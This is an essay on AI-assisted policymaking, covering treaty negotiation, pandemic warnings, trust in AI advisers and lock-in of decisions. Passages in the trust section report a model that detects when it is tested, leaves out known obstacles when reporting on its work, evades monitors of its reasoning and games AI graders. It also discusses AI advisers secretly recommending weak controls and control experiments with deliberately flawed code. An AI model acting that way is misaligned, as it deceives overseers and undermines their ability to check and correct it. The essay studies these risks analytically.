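This is a good reason to test negotiating rules before a summit, but not to assume that the winning rule would work at one, because the simulated regions have no voters such as coal miners. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) criticises RICE-N for leaving out social factors and groups other than governments.

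Sometimes the demands of two sides cannot both be met. If one country insists on at least 60 per cent of a river's water and its neighbour insists on at least 50, no division will satisfy both, though AI could look for something else to trade, such as electricity or money. The states along the Colorado River had excellent shared simulations and still could not agree on who should use less water. Likewise, Daley argues that a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race has no reason to accept monitoring, however well it works.

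### Where speed helps

If infections in a pandemic double every 4 days, governments that agree on a joint response after 2 days instead of 30 start with 1/128 as many cases. AI could shorten several steps. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that it could detect a dangerous virus early enough to contain it, and give each user of a contact-tracing app advice based on detailed personal information. It could also recalculate every night which hospitals most need vaccines.

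However, governments act on such a calculation only if they have already agreed to share the vaccines, and AI can speed up the emergency response much more easily than those negotiations. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, adopted in 2025, and left the rules for sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines for later talks.

Disarmament depends even more on consent. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley notes that no scientist had calculated either number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and faster analysis would not have settled that. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) similarly finds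 that verification has often been blamed for failed talks on space weapons when politics was the bigger obstacle.

Leaders who want an agreement can accept weak checks on compliance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts how President Kennedy's advisers unanimously advised him to insist on inspections as part of a ban on nuclear weapons in space. Kennedy overruled them and accepted a ban that the United States could monitor only with its own equipment.

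A treaty on AI would need the same kind of consent in much less time. Scientists spent two decades developing ways to verify a nuclear test ban, while a company can train a new AI system in months. Inspectors would also have to find a forbidden system before its makers copied it. Daley therefore suggests that countries test monitoring methods together in short cycles, starting with unofficial exercises, before they fix their positions in treaty talks.

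### Easier for plotters too

The same tools could help a few companies fix prices or a few officers plan a coup. The more people a conspiracy needs, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. If 20 plotters each have an independent 5 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 14 per cent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) considers how to adapt existing remedies, including fines, audits, rewards for whistleblowers and leniency for those who confess. Leniency works on human conspirators because they fear prison, but an AI delegate has no such fear, so its designers would have to build in a duty to report crimes. Auditors would have little to examine if a mediator deleted its records.

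Delegates may also misjudge what people want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees after interviewing each of them for less than ten minutes. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees were broadly satisfied, but one ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. A government's wishes are much harder to establish, and a delegate that does what a president wants may still serve the country's citizens badly.

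The same experiment gives the best evidence that stronger agents get better deals. In parallel markets where nobody exchanged the goods, Anthropic randomly gave people either its best model at the time or its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People did not notice the difference, rating the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A poor country using a cheaper, weaker model could lose a little on every clause of a treaty and think it had done well. It could not easily make up for the weaker model with better instructions, because telling agents to bargain hard made no significant difference in this experiment, unlike in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, where every agent used the same model.

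Forethought takes these dangers seriously and calls the balance of benefits and harms an open question. Its main reply is that the world may need better coordination to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely, because competition otherwise pushes every developer to race ahead. It also expects companies to build coordination tools anyway, so people who start early can influence how the tools work and who gets them. To guard against AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims, it suggests running older, cheaper models alongside them and investigating any disagreement. It considers some uses fairly safe, such as mediation that everyone can watch.

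Expecting others to build the tools is a good reason to help shape them, but a weaker reason to speed up their development. The safer uses also help least with arms control, where governments most need confidentiality, which conspirators need too. The problem of some parties having better AI delegates than others is easier to address. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, everyone had access to the same model, and when some players used the delegate, those who didn't also gained. Treaty negotiators could likewise agree to use one model for every country, though its developer would then have some influence over all those countries.

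## Would institutions act on AI advice, and when should they trust it?

Forecasts, simulations and AI-drafted treaties are useful only if governments act on them. Governments often do little with good warnings from people, so the problem may not be a lack of good advice. The Covid-19 pandemic is a good test case because official bodies had warned of a similar event, and a public inquiry has since examined how Britain responded to the warnings.

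### The warnings before Covid-19

In September 2019, a few months before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A world at risk* (2019) warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world's economy. The World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up the board, whose 15 members were political leaders, agency heads and experts. The members found that governments had failed to carry out, or had carried out badly, many of the recommendations made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic. They thought the world had the tools to protect itself but lacked leadership.

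A month later, an American exercise called Event 201 ended with 65 million simulated deaths from an imaginary coronavirus. Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) adds that the White House had dismantled its global health security unit, and that local health departments had lost more than 55,000 workers between 2008 and 2018. Crimson Contagion, a government exercise in 2019, had exposed serious gaps. Think Global Health blames these gaps on twenty years of neglect, not on one administration. When the pandemic came, President Trump said nobody had known it would happen, according to a New York Times report carried by Pulse Uganda.

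In 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. In 2018, Britain ranked a pandemic among its most serious security risks, according to openDemocracy. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) found that 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, after the first wave. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 had repeatedly revealed weaknesses in testing, contact tracing, isolation, hospital capacity and border controls.

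The inquiry gives several reasons for the inaction. The government moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, although the pandemic work was already behind schedule. Officials wrote long plans instead of building the systems the plans described. People changed jobs and took their knowledge with them. Because the government published little about the exercises, few outsiders could complain that nothing had happened.

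Foresight had failed too, because Britain had prepared for the wrong disease. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that a former chief medical officer regretted that Britain had relied on an influenza plan. Public Health England expected to handle a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection, and the health department had shelved its work on mass quarantine. South Korea was ready to contain a much larger outbreak because it had learned from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, but no country can learn from an existential catastrophe in that way.

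Once the pandemic began, knowing the danger was still not enough to make governments act promptly. Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement on its second report. In that report, *Module 2 Report* (2025), she writes that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 per cent of people might catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. She estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 of England's first-wave deaths, or 48 per cent. That estimate has to come from a model, because the earlier lockdown never happened.

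The second wave is better evidence that lack of foresight was not the main obstacle. Scientists had predicted it for months, and the governments had far better data and more tests than in the spring, but most again acted late. Scotland quickly used strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, so the others could probably have done more with what they knew.

### Would an AI adviser have changed the response?

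Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented most of the damage. His argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of that year.

Covid-19 cost more than $10 trillion, so if a pandemic like it strikes every 50 years, the average loss is $200 billion a year. Shulman thinks it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year on prevention, including sensors that might have identified the virus in the first patients in Wuhan. An AI adviser could have made the case for this spending to every finance ministry before the outbreak.

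The adviser would also have changed what was safe for officials to do. Officials in Wuhan had reason to play down bad news that could end their careers. If an AI working towards the country's goals had advised them to report it, they could have cited that advice in their defence. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention delayed other laboratories' tests while it struggled to fix its own faulty test. An AI could have shown the president the harm each week of delay would do, including the votes it would lose.

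Vaccines raised a similar problem. A minister could look foolish for buying a vaccine that failed, but might escape blame for buying too little of one that worked. Shulman argues that if everyone could read the adviser's estimate, ignoring it would become the more embarrassing choice. In his view, good advice not only informs leaders but, if enough people trust it, also changes their incentives.

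The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power, and that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that such tactics work only when voters blame the wrong people, and that even 5 per cent of voters using honest AI to assign blame could decide elections. Leaders also wouldn't need to persuade everyone to trust one system, because they could use an AI that their own allies had built or checked.

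The British evidence supports part of Shulman's case. A small emergency team had to drop some work whenever a new crisis arrived, and AI could have done some of that work. When Covid-19 struck, Scotland had not finished acting on 8 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. The unfinished work included updating the pandemic strategy and guidance, which AI could have drafted quickly, but also fitting protective masks to staff and expanding social care, which take people and money. Officials were also already producing plans in place of working systems, and faster drafting could have added to this problem.

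Advice that shields officials from blame can also protect a bad decision. British ministers often said they were "following the science", which Hallett says gave the false impression that scientific advice alone determined their decisions. Some scientists received threats as a result. An AI adviser would give ministers the same excuse, much as the fire models in New York made closing stations easier to defend.

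AI advice would probably have helped most where leaders wanted to act but didn't know how, or feared blame for acting. It would have helped less in autumn 2020, when governments had clear advice but disliked the sacrifices it required. Preparing for an existential threat is more like autumn 2020, because the sacrifices come long before any benefit.

### A simulation that changed a university's plans

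At least one detailed account describes officials using LLM agents to change a real plan. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) covers about 16 months of work with Carnegie Mellon University's emergency team. The five staff members most involved included specialists in disaster recovery, public relations and social media. They had not routinely used simulations before, and they did not promise to act on the results.

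| Agents | What the team saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Students spreading rumours online during a lockdown | The team doubted the results, so the project switched to evacuating the graduation ceremony |
| 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | The team asked for bottlenecks, wheelchair routes, volunteers and realistic announcements |
| 3,000 | Students leaving a realistic stadium in bad weather | The team used recordings to train volunteers |
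| About 13,000 | Students, families and volunteers in the full stadium | The team tested new evacuation plans |

The team rejected the first version because nobody could check whether its simulated rumours were realistic. Real rumours spread in private chats that the staff could not read. The staff could check a simulated graduation ceremony, because they see a real one every year.

Mistakes in the later versions prompted the staff to mention things they had not thought to say in interviews. When every agent walked at the same speed, one staff member asked about people who needed a ramp. In the final version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages, while ordinary program rules moved the agent through the crowd.

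The researchers watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that more than half of the people there were family and friends. Many students went to look for their relatives afterwards, which caused the worst crowding. The simulation had included only students, so the researchers rebuilt it. In the new version, an ordinary exit took about 20 minutes, as it did in real life. A senior member of the team said this match gave them "some baseline trust".

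They then simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long 80 per cent of the crowd took to leave. Moving the volunteers, one of the team's first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit at the north-west corner cut the time by 23 per cent in the severe weather scenario. One staff member suggested a temporary gate behind the stage, but it did worse than the north-west exit in the simulation and the team dropped it.

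The university adopted two changes. It began training volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affects only part of the stadium, and it wrote separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The proposed new exit went to a formal feasibility review. The police take charge in a bomb threat, so the team could not carry out all of its ideas.

Few studies of AI simulation can report real decisions like these, but the grounds for trust were weaker than they may seem. The team used the 3,000-agent recordings for training before anyone noticed that the simulation left out more than half the crowd. The researchers also built the final version after watching the ceremony they compared it with, so the match did not fully validate the simulation. The next year's ceremony would have been a better test.

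Even a perfect match would have covered only a calm exit. Li and colleagues describe how the team extended its trust from the ordinary case to emergencies, which it had no chance to observe. The weather model trained without strong storms shows the danger, because it did well on ordinary weather but badly on the worst hurricanes. The researchers also did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

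Existential threats do not recur every year, so officials cannot repeatedly check a simulation against them. Li and colleagues say that simulations are most useful where officials can observe a recurring event, control the relevant decisions and judge the results in practical terms. They list climate adaptation and national security among the subjects that often do not meet these conditions. An institution could still test parts of a larger model against recurring events. For example, seasonal influenza fills hospitals every winter, so a health ministry could test how well a pandemic model predicts the way hospitals share patients, though not how well it predicts people's behavior when millions are dying.

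### What governments use now

Governments already buy AI advice, but they have published little about its effects. UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025) reports that the forecasting company Mantic aims to warn businesses and governments of events such as supply disruptions and geopolitical shocks. The Straits Times gives no details of the company's work for the British government, and there seems to be no public evidence of whether its forecasts changed any official decisions. British departments can also use an AI platform that tracks supply chains, following a pilot that began in 2021, according to IT Brief UK.

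Many governments in the United States may not know what AI they use. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) reports that state legislatures considered 150 bills on government use of AI in 2024, but only ten required a comprehensive inventory. RAND also gives a hypothetical example in which AI helps a county decide where to build cheap housing by comparing flood risks, transport and local services.

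The policymaking process that AI would join can be poor. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, who formerly led data science at Downing Street, recalls seeing four men with pizza and beer write a policy there overnight for announcement the next morning. She supports using new tools in policymaking and says most failures occur because nobody asked the right questions.

Gilbert's main example is a reform of the probation service in England and Wales, which supervises offenders outside prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice, without running a pilot, gave 21 private companies contracts that paid them partly for reducing reoffending. The data on reoffending took two years to arrive and could not show which company was responsible for any improvement. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders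 committed 22 per cent more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

An AI could easily have spotted the problem with the payments, but probation staff had already objected to the reform. An AI that repeated their objections would have helped only if ministers had been obliged to answer them.

Researchers have compared AI forecasts with actual events and simulated agents with real people, and Li and colleagues recorded changes to a real plan. None of this work shows that an institution with AI advice makes better decisions than a similar one without it. A government could test this by giving AI advice to half of its regional emergency teams, chosen at random, and having outside experts judge how all the teams perform in the same drills.

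### Trusting the adviser too much

Officials may also come to trust AI advice too readily. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 5 per cent of questions and officials catch 60 per cent of its mistakes, so 2 per cent of its answers are uncaught mistakes. A better version is wrong on only 3 per cent of questions, but officials no longer check carefully and catch only 10 per cent of its mistakes. Uncaught mistakes rise to 2.7 per cent of answers, and decisions get worse even though the adviser has improved.

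Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that the way people use LLM simulations leads policymakers to treat them as reliable predictions of the future. In older simulations, a user moved sliders and compared many runs. With LLM agents, a user tends to describe a situation, read the resulting story and judge whether it sounds plausible. Chen thinks greater accuracy alone would not solve the problem.

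As evidence, Chen cites an experiment by Matthias Stadler and colleagues in which students researched the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users found the task easier but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. Chen notes that this happened even though the AI's answers were accurate. The experiment did not measure whether people accept wrong advice, and students with little at stake may behave differently from ministers. But someone who hasn't thought through the reasons for a recommendation is less likely to notice when circumstances change and those reasons no longer apply.

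Strength in one area can also hide weakness in another. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but lacking in wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and it often does more than the task requires. This is one reviewer's judgement, although Mowshowitz reports that most other users' feedback was also negative.

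An AI adviser might also settle for its first idea, or prefer its own plan to a better one from an official. A ministry can guard against both by asking the AI for several different plans and having people compare them with the official's plan without knowing who wrote each one.

### Asking AI about the dangers of AI

Shulman gives the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a proposal that suits OpenAI. The government could not easily tell whether the advice was good or the company had influenced it. An AI that secretly pursued its own aims would have another reason to recommend weak controls, and might do so whichever company built it.

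Shulman recommends imagining the interested parties swapped as a habit of fair reasoning, and officials could use the same idea to test an AI adviser for favouritism. They could ask for advice on 200 invented incidents, each written twice, with OpenAI at fault in one version and a rival in the other. If the recommended penalties differ systematically, the adviser is biased. But this test would miss a bias in favour of AI companies in general.

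A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the previous version did. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. Using a second AI to approve the first one's advice could therefore select for advice that merely looks good.

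None of this proves that the model has hidden aims. But an adviser can mislead a minister without saying anything false by leaving out an obstacle, and ministers rarely have time to check for omissions.

In the long term, Shulman proposes developing rules of reasoning and checking so strict that an honest AI could pass them but a deceptive one would fail. Researchers could test the rules by training an AI to lie. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did something similar on a small scale. It had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws, and tried to obtain working code without letting the flaws through. The methods helped but did not catch every flaw. Policy advice is harder to check than code, because officials can't test a treaty the way programmers can test a program.

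### What would justify trust?

An AI adviser needs a scored record on questions like the ones it will face. Officials could slip plans with a known serious flaw into its ordinary work and count how often it reports the flaw. If it catches the flaw in all of 300 varied plans, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such flaws, because an adviser that missed 1 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. This holds only if the AI can't tell the planted plans from real ones, and officials would learn little about kinds of flaw they didn't plant.

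The record also applies to only one version of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra reports obstacles less reliably than its predecessor, so a ministry that relied on the predecessor's record when upgrading would have been misled. Ministries should repeat the tests on each new version and keep the old one running until the new one passes.

A good record on short forecasts is useful but does not show that an adviser can judge a threat decades away. Shulman suggests asking AI systems to predict past discoveries, such as quantum mechanics, from earlier evidence. However, few such tests are independent. An AI that has learned the answer about quantum mechanics also has a strong hint about nuclear weapons, so getting both right may be little more evidence of its judgment than getting one right.

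When an AI adviser's track record can't settle whether to trust it, officials have to examine its assumptions. The adviser should state what its recommendation depends on and what would change it. For a pandemic plan, it might state that the policy works if at least half of infected people stay at home, and fails if most people spread the virus before they feel ill. Officials can then look for evidence on those two points. If ministries also published their assumptions, as Mulgan proposes, it would be easier to see where an AI's assumptions differ from theirs. The assumptions an AI lists may not be the ones that produced its answer, so officials should change one at a time and check that the recommendation changes as it should.

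Comparing independent advisers can reveal errors that would go unnoticed with only one. Shulman imagines political rivals each training an AI to predict events accurately and finding that their systems agree, much as scientists of different religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs. This agreement would be good evidence against political bias. But the systems could still share an error, so at least one adviser should be a group of people who write down their conclusions before they see the AI's.

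The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that outside experts challenge the design of pandemic exercises, and that governments publish the lessons within three months and, within six, a plan stating who will act on each. Governments could apply the same deadlines to serious warnings from AI. A minister could still reject the advice but would have to give reasons in public, and Parliament could ask a year later whether the promised work was finished. The government can adopt this rule without waiting for better AI. If it had applied to Exercise Cygnus, the 14 unfinished lessons would have been public long before the pandemic.

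## How could planning with AI lock in a bad decision?

Published reasons and follow-up deadlines help a government notice its mistakes, but that is little use if nobody can undo them. Planning with AI could make some mistakes harder to undo, even if nobody intends this and the AI has no aims of its own.

### Power stations and habits

The best-known example of lock-in through physical investment is carbon lock-in, in which power stations, pipelines and the industries around them keep an economy burning fossil fuels after better options appear. Suppose electricity from a new coal-fired station costs $70 a megawatt-hour, of which $40 pays for construction and $30 for fuel and staff. Before construction starts, wind power at $50 is cheaper. Once the station is built, the construction money is already spent, so switching to wind would save money only if wind cost less than $30. A government that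 trusted the large energy models in 2010, when all their projections overstated the future cost of solar power, could have built such a station and still be running it.

AI can strengthen carbon lock-in by improving existing technology. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, points out that companies typically use AI to make existing industries slightly more efficient, which can prolong unsustainable ones. If AI cut the coal station's running cost from $30 to $25, wind power would have to become even cheaper to replace it.

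Working habits can be just as hard to change. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts the economist Brian Arthur's equation for how people get stuck with a technology. The payoff from relying on AI is roughly:

P(n)/C + rn

Here P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of users, and r is what each user gains when one more person works the same way. At first, AI gives equally good results for less effort. As more people stop checking its answers, undetected errors spread and P falls, but each user may still have reason to keep using it.

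For example, an analyst who works without AI might spend ten hours on each question and get 90 per cent right, which is 0.09 correct answers an hour. With AI, each question takes two hours. Even if spreading errors reduce the share of correct answers to 60 per cent, the analyst still produces 0.3 an hour. By this measure nobody should go back to working without AI, although the ministry's advice has become much worse. The measure is reasonable for routine letters but bad for decisions about a nuclear crisis, because the analyst benefits from the saved hours while the public suffers from the errors.

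### Commitments that AI enforces

Governments can usually renegotiate or break a treaty, but AI might take away both options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how two countries might do this by designing all their military and law-enforcement AI systems to uphold a treaty and inspecting each other's systems to confirm it. Both might want such a treaty because it would spare them a war.

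For example, the treaty might ban spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, because a climate model predicts that this would disrupt the monsoon. Thirty years later, warming could be much worse than the model predicted, and spraying could be the least bad option. If the treaty has no amendment procedure, the countries' own AI systems would still stop them from spraying.

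*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will never help it trample on other countries. AI already helps develop new AI, so each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. This would probably mean making the systems' goals hard to change, although developers may need to change them to prevent accidents. The paper also warns that the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

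An exit clause limits the harm from a bad treaty but also makes a good one less reliable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### One mistake in many places

A mistake is easier to correct when somebody else has done something different. Suppose 20 countries adopt pandemic plans, each with a one in ten chance of a fatal flaw. On average two plans fail, whether the countries plan independently or all adopt the same plan from one AI. But sharing a plan raises the chance that all 20 fail from practically zero to one in ten. When only some plans fail, the other countries can send help and offer an example of what works. Scotland's early local measures gave the rest of Britain such an example in autumn 2020.

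*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that having a second AI check an AI's plan may only create false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots.

AI could also make people's beliefs more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a feedback loop in which LLMs learn from what people write, people adopt views from LLMs, and new LLMs learn from those people. In the paper's mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from their own measurements. An LLM combines their estimates and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimate, so everyone counts some evidence twice. The LLM then learns from the updated estimates, and the double counting continues.

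The outcome depends on this product:

number of people × the LLM's trust in each person × each person's trust in the LLM

A trust of 1 means taking someone else's estimate at its stated reliability, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. The group eventually finds the right answer if the product is 1 or less, but above 1 it settles on a wrong answer, however many new measurements people make. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to lock in a wrong answer.

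Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as a group grows, so even an LLM with a billion users would not necessarily cause lock-in. If the LLM gives each of 100 people a hundredth of full weight, the product exceeds 1 only when people trust the LLM more than themselves. Officials facing a threat that none of them has experienced might well trust it that much. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the LLM learns from sources other than people, both of which could prevent lock-in.

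Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 LLM agents repeatedly consulting an LLM "authority" that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents' views converged near one extreme. The same small model was used for both the agents and the authority, and the prompts specified how much the agents should trust the authority. The simulation therefore shows how lock-in might happen, but not that real people would behave this way.

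The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

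Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have settled on the subjects for which they found ChatGPT useful, so a narrower range of concepts doesn't mean they came to hold false beliefs. A more relevant test for governments would compare how much countries' risk assessments differed before and after their officials started using the same AI.

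### Losing the skill to overrule AI

Officials can't sensibly overrule an AI if none of them could have done the analysis. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the work that used to turn beginners into experts. Suppose a ministry has 40 pandemic analysts and one retires each year. If it stops hiring because AI can do the junior work, after ten years it still has 30 analysts, all experienced, and it may notice no problem. After 30 years it has ten, all close to retirement, and nobody to replace them.

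*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines government around 2049, argues that institutions could permanently lose their expertise in long-term risk. In its scenario, specialists leave because urgent business constantly interrupts their work. Once too few remain, rebuilding their expertise would compete for money with highly capable AI, and the paper concludes that no rational institution would pay for it. That conclusion is too strong, because governments pay for backups that look wasteful in normal times, such as armies during peace. But a government would have to decide to keep human analysts as a backup, since they would lose any comparison based on cost.

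*Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that AI could also help people keep their skills by giving them simulated practice. Pilots already use simulators to learn how to handle engine failures. But engineers know how an aeroplane behaves when an engine fails, and nobody has comparable knowledge of an engineered pandemic. If the AI that advises the analysts also designs their exercises, the analysts will get little practice at noticing what the AI misses.

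### Fixing values before anyone has examined them

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, presents the strongest case that AI could make lock-in nearly permanent. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values for millions or even trillions of years. Past rulers could not do this because they died, their successors disagreed with them, and rebels or foreign armies overthrew their governments. The paper mostly leaves aside whether lock-in is likely or desirable.

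MacAskill summarises how a dominant country or alliance could use AGI to lock in a constitution. It would write the constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, give that AGI authority over all police and military machines, and store copies of it in several places. As newer AI systems learn and change, the country or alliance could reload the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of the men who wrote the American constitution and asking them what it means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

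Storing the information would be the easy part. A calculation in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that a computer keeps five copies of every bit and corrects errors each day by majority vote. With five such archives in different places, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have more than a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a billion years without an error, as long as someone kept replacing worn-out hardware.

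Rulers might also reach this point gradually. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. The decisive step could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

In the same discussion, a critic objects that fixed goals can still go wrong through bad reasoning. Suppose a civilisation permanently adopts the goal of maximising happiness, and its AI systems then accept a persuasive but mistaken argument about what happiness is. They would then pursue something else under the same stated goal. The civilisation could try to prevent this by banning philosophy, but new technologies keep raising philosophical questions. The respondent on the report's side broadly accepts the objection and suggests repeating the reasoning under different conditions and having many people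 and AI systems review it.

The objection shows that permanent rule might not preserve what its founders wanted, but it would be no less dangerous. People living under an AI that had misunderstood its constitution would be no more able to change course than if the AI had understood it perfectly.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but it still stops working properly over time. These examples suggest that immortality alone doesn't keep values stable, but they are weaker evidence about a system that can consult its original version, which no firm or city can do. Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition and promote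 careful moral debate could itself cause lock-in. A world body with the power to enforce an AI's plan for survival could do the same.

Planners could fix values too early without wanting to rule forever. If an AI ran a country's energy system for 50 years using the discount rate its designers chose, it would apply one generation's view of how much the future matters to the next two. A European empire that had built a long-term planning system in 1750 would probably have written slavery into the system's rules.

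### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why planners should be more cautious about decisions they can't undo. Damming a valley changes it permanently, while preserving it leaves a government free to build the dam later. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value, preserving it has an extra benefit that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

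Suppose an AI recommends an irreversible plan, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the model behind it is right.

| | Model right (70%) | Model wrong (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | Gain 100 | Lose 150 | 25 |
| Wait to learn, then act only if the model is right | Gain 100 | 0 | 70, minus the cost of delay |

Waiting avoids a 30 per cent chance of losing 150, which is an average loss of 45. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay causes a loss of less than 45, even though acting now gains 25 on average.

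The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the government gets a test result that is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 47 minus the loss from delay, so it is better only if that loss is less than 22. If the government learns nothing, waiting has no advantage. This is a serious problem with existential threats because time alone may bring no new evidence. A government that waits therefore needs to fund research that could show whether the model is wrong.

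Making a plan easier to undo also reduces the need to wait. If the government could limit its loss to 50 when the model is wrong, acting now would gain 55 on average, and waiting would be better only if the delay caused a loss of less than 15.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Failing to act can also be irreversible. If waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 1,000 that acting now would prevent, the expected loss from waiting is 50. That is more than 45, so the government should act even though the model may be wrong.

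In March 2020, for example, the British government could have locked down against Covid-19 and lifted the lockdown a week later if the scientists had been mistaken. This would have been expensive, but deaths caused by delay could not be reversed. Concern for irreversible harm therefore favoured acting early, although a lockdown was the more drastic step.

With climate change, acting now and waiting are both partly irreversible. A government can't recover the money it spends on wind farms, but much of the carbon dioxide it emits while waiting for better damage estimates will stay in the air for centuries. AI raises the same difficulty. If a developer publishes a dangerous system for anyone to download, no later law can recall all the copies. A country that delays training a powerful system can train it later, but the delay could let a less careful rival get ahead, or postpone a tool that would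 have stopped a pandemic.

Some lock-in is deliberate and good. Constitutions make it hard for a temporary majority to abolish elections, and MacAskill notes that leaving every option open could seem reckless if it lets a fascist government take over later. A useful test is whether a commitment protects people's ability to correct other mistakes, as free elections do, or removes it.

### Keeping a way back

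Staged commitments let a government learn by acting. Suppose it first carries out a tenth of the plan in the example, gaining 10 if the model is right and losing 15 if it is wrong. If the government learns from this stage whether the model is right, and continues only if it is, the average gain is 65.5, minus whatever is lost by delaying the rest. That is almost as good as waiting for perfect information, and the first stage may produce evidence that waiting would not. But some plans can't work if only partly carried out, and each stage creates jobs and suppliers that make the plan harder to stop.

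Expiry dates end a policy unless someone renews it, so inaction helps prevent lock-in. They suit powers that a government gives to an AI, such as control of a power grid for two years, provided that renewal requires a real review. They suit restraints on weapons less well. New START's limits on nuclear weapons, for example, ended when the treaty expired.

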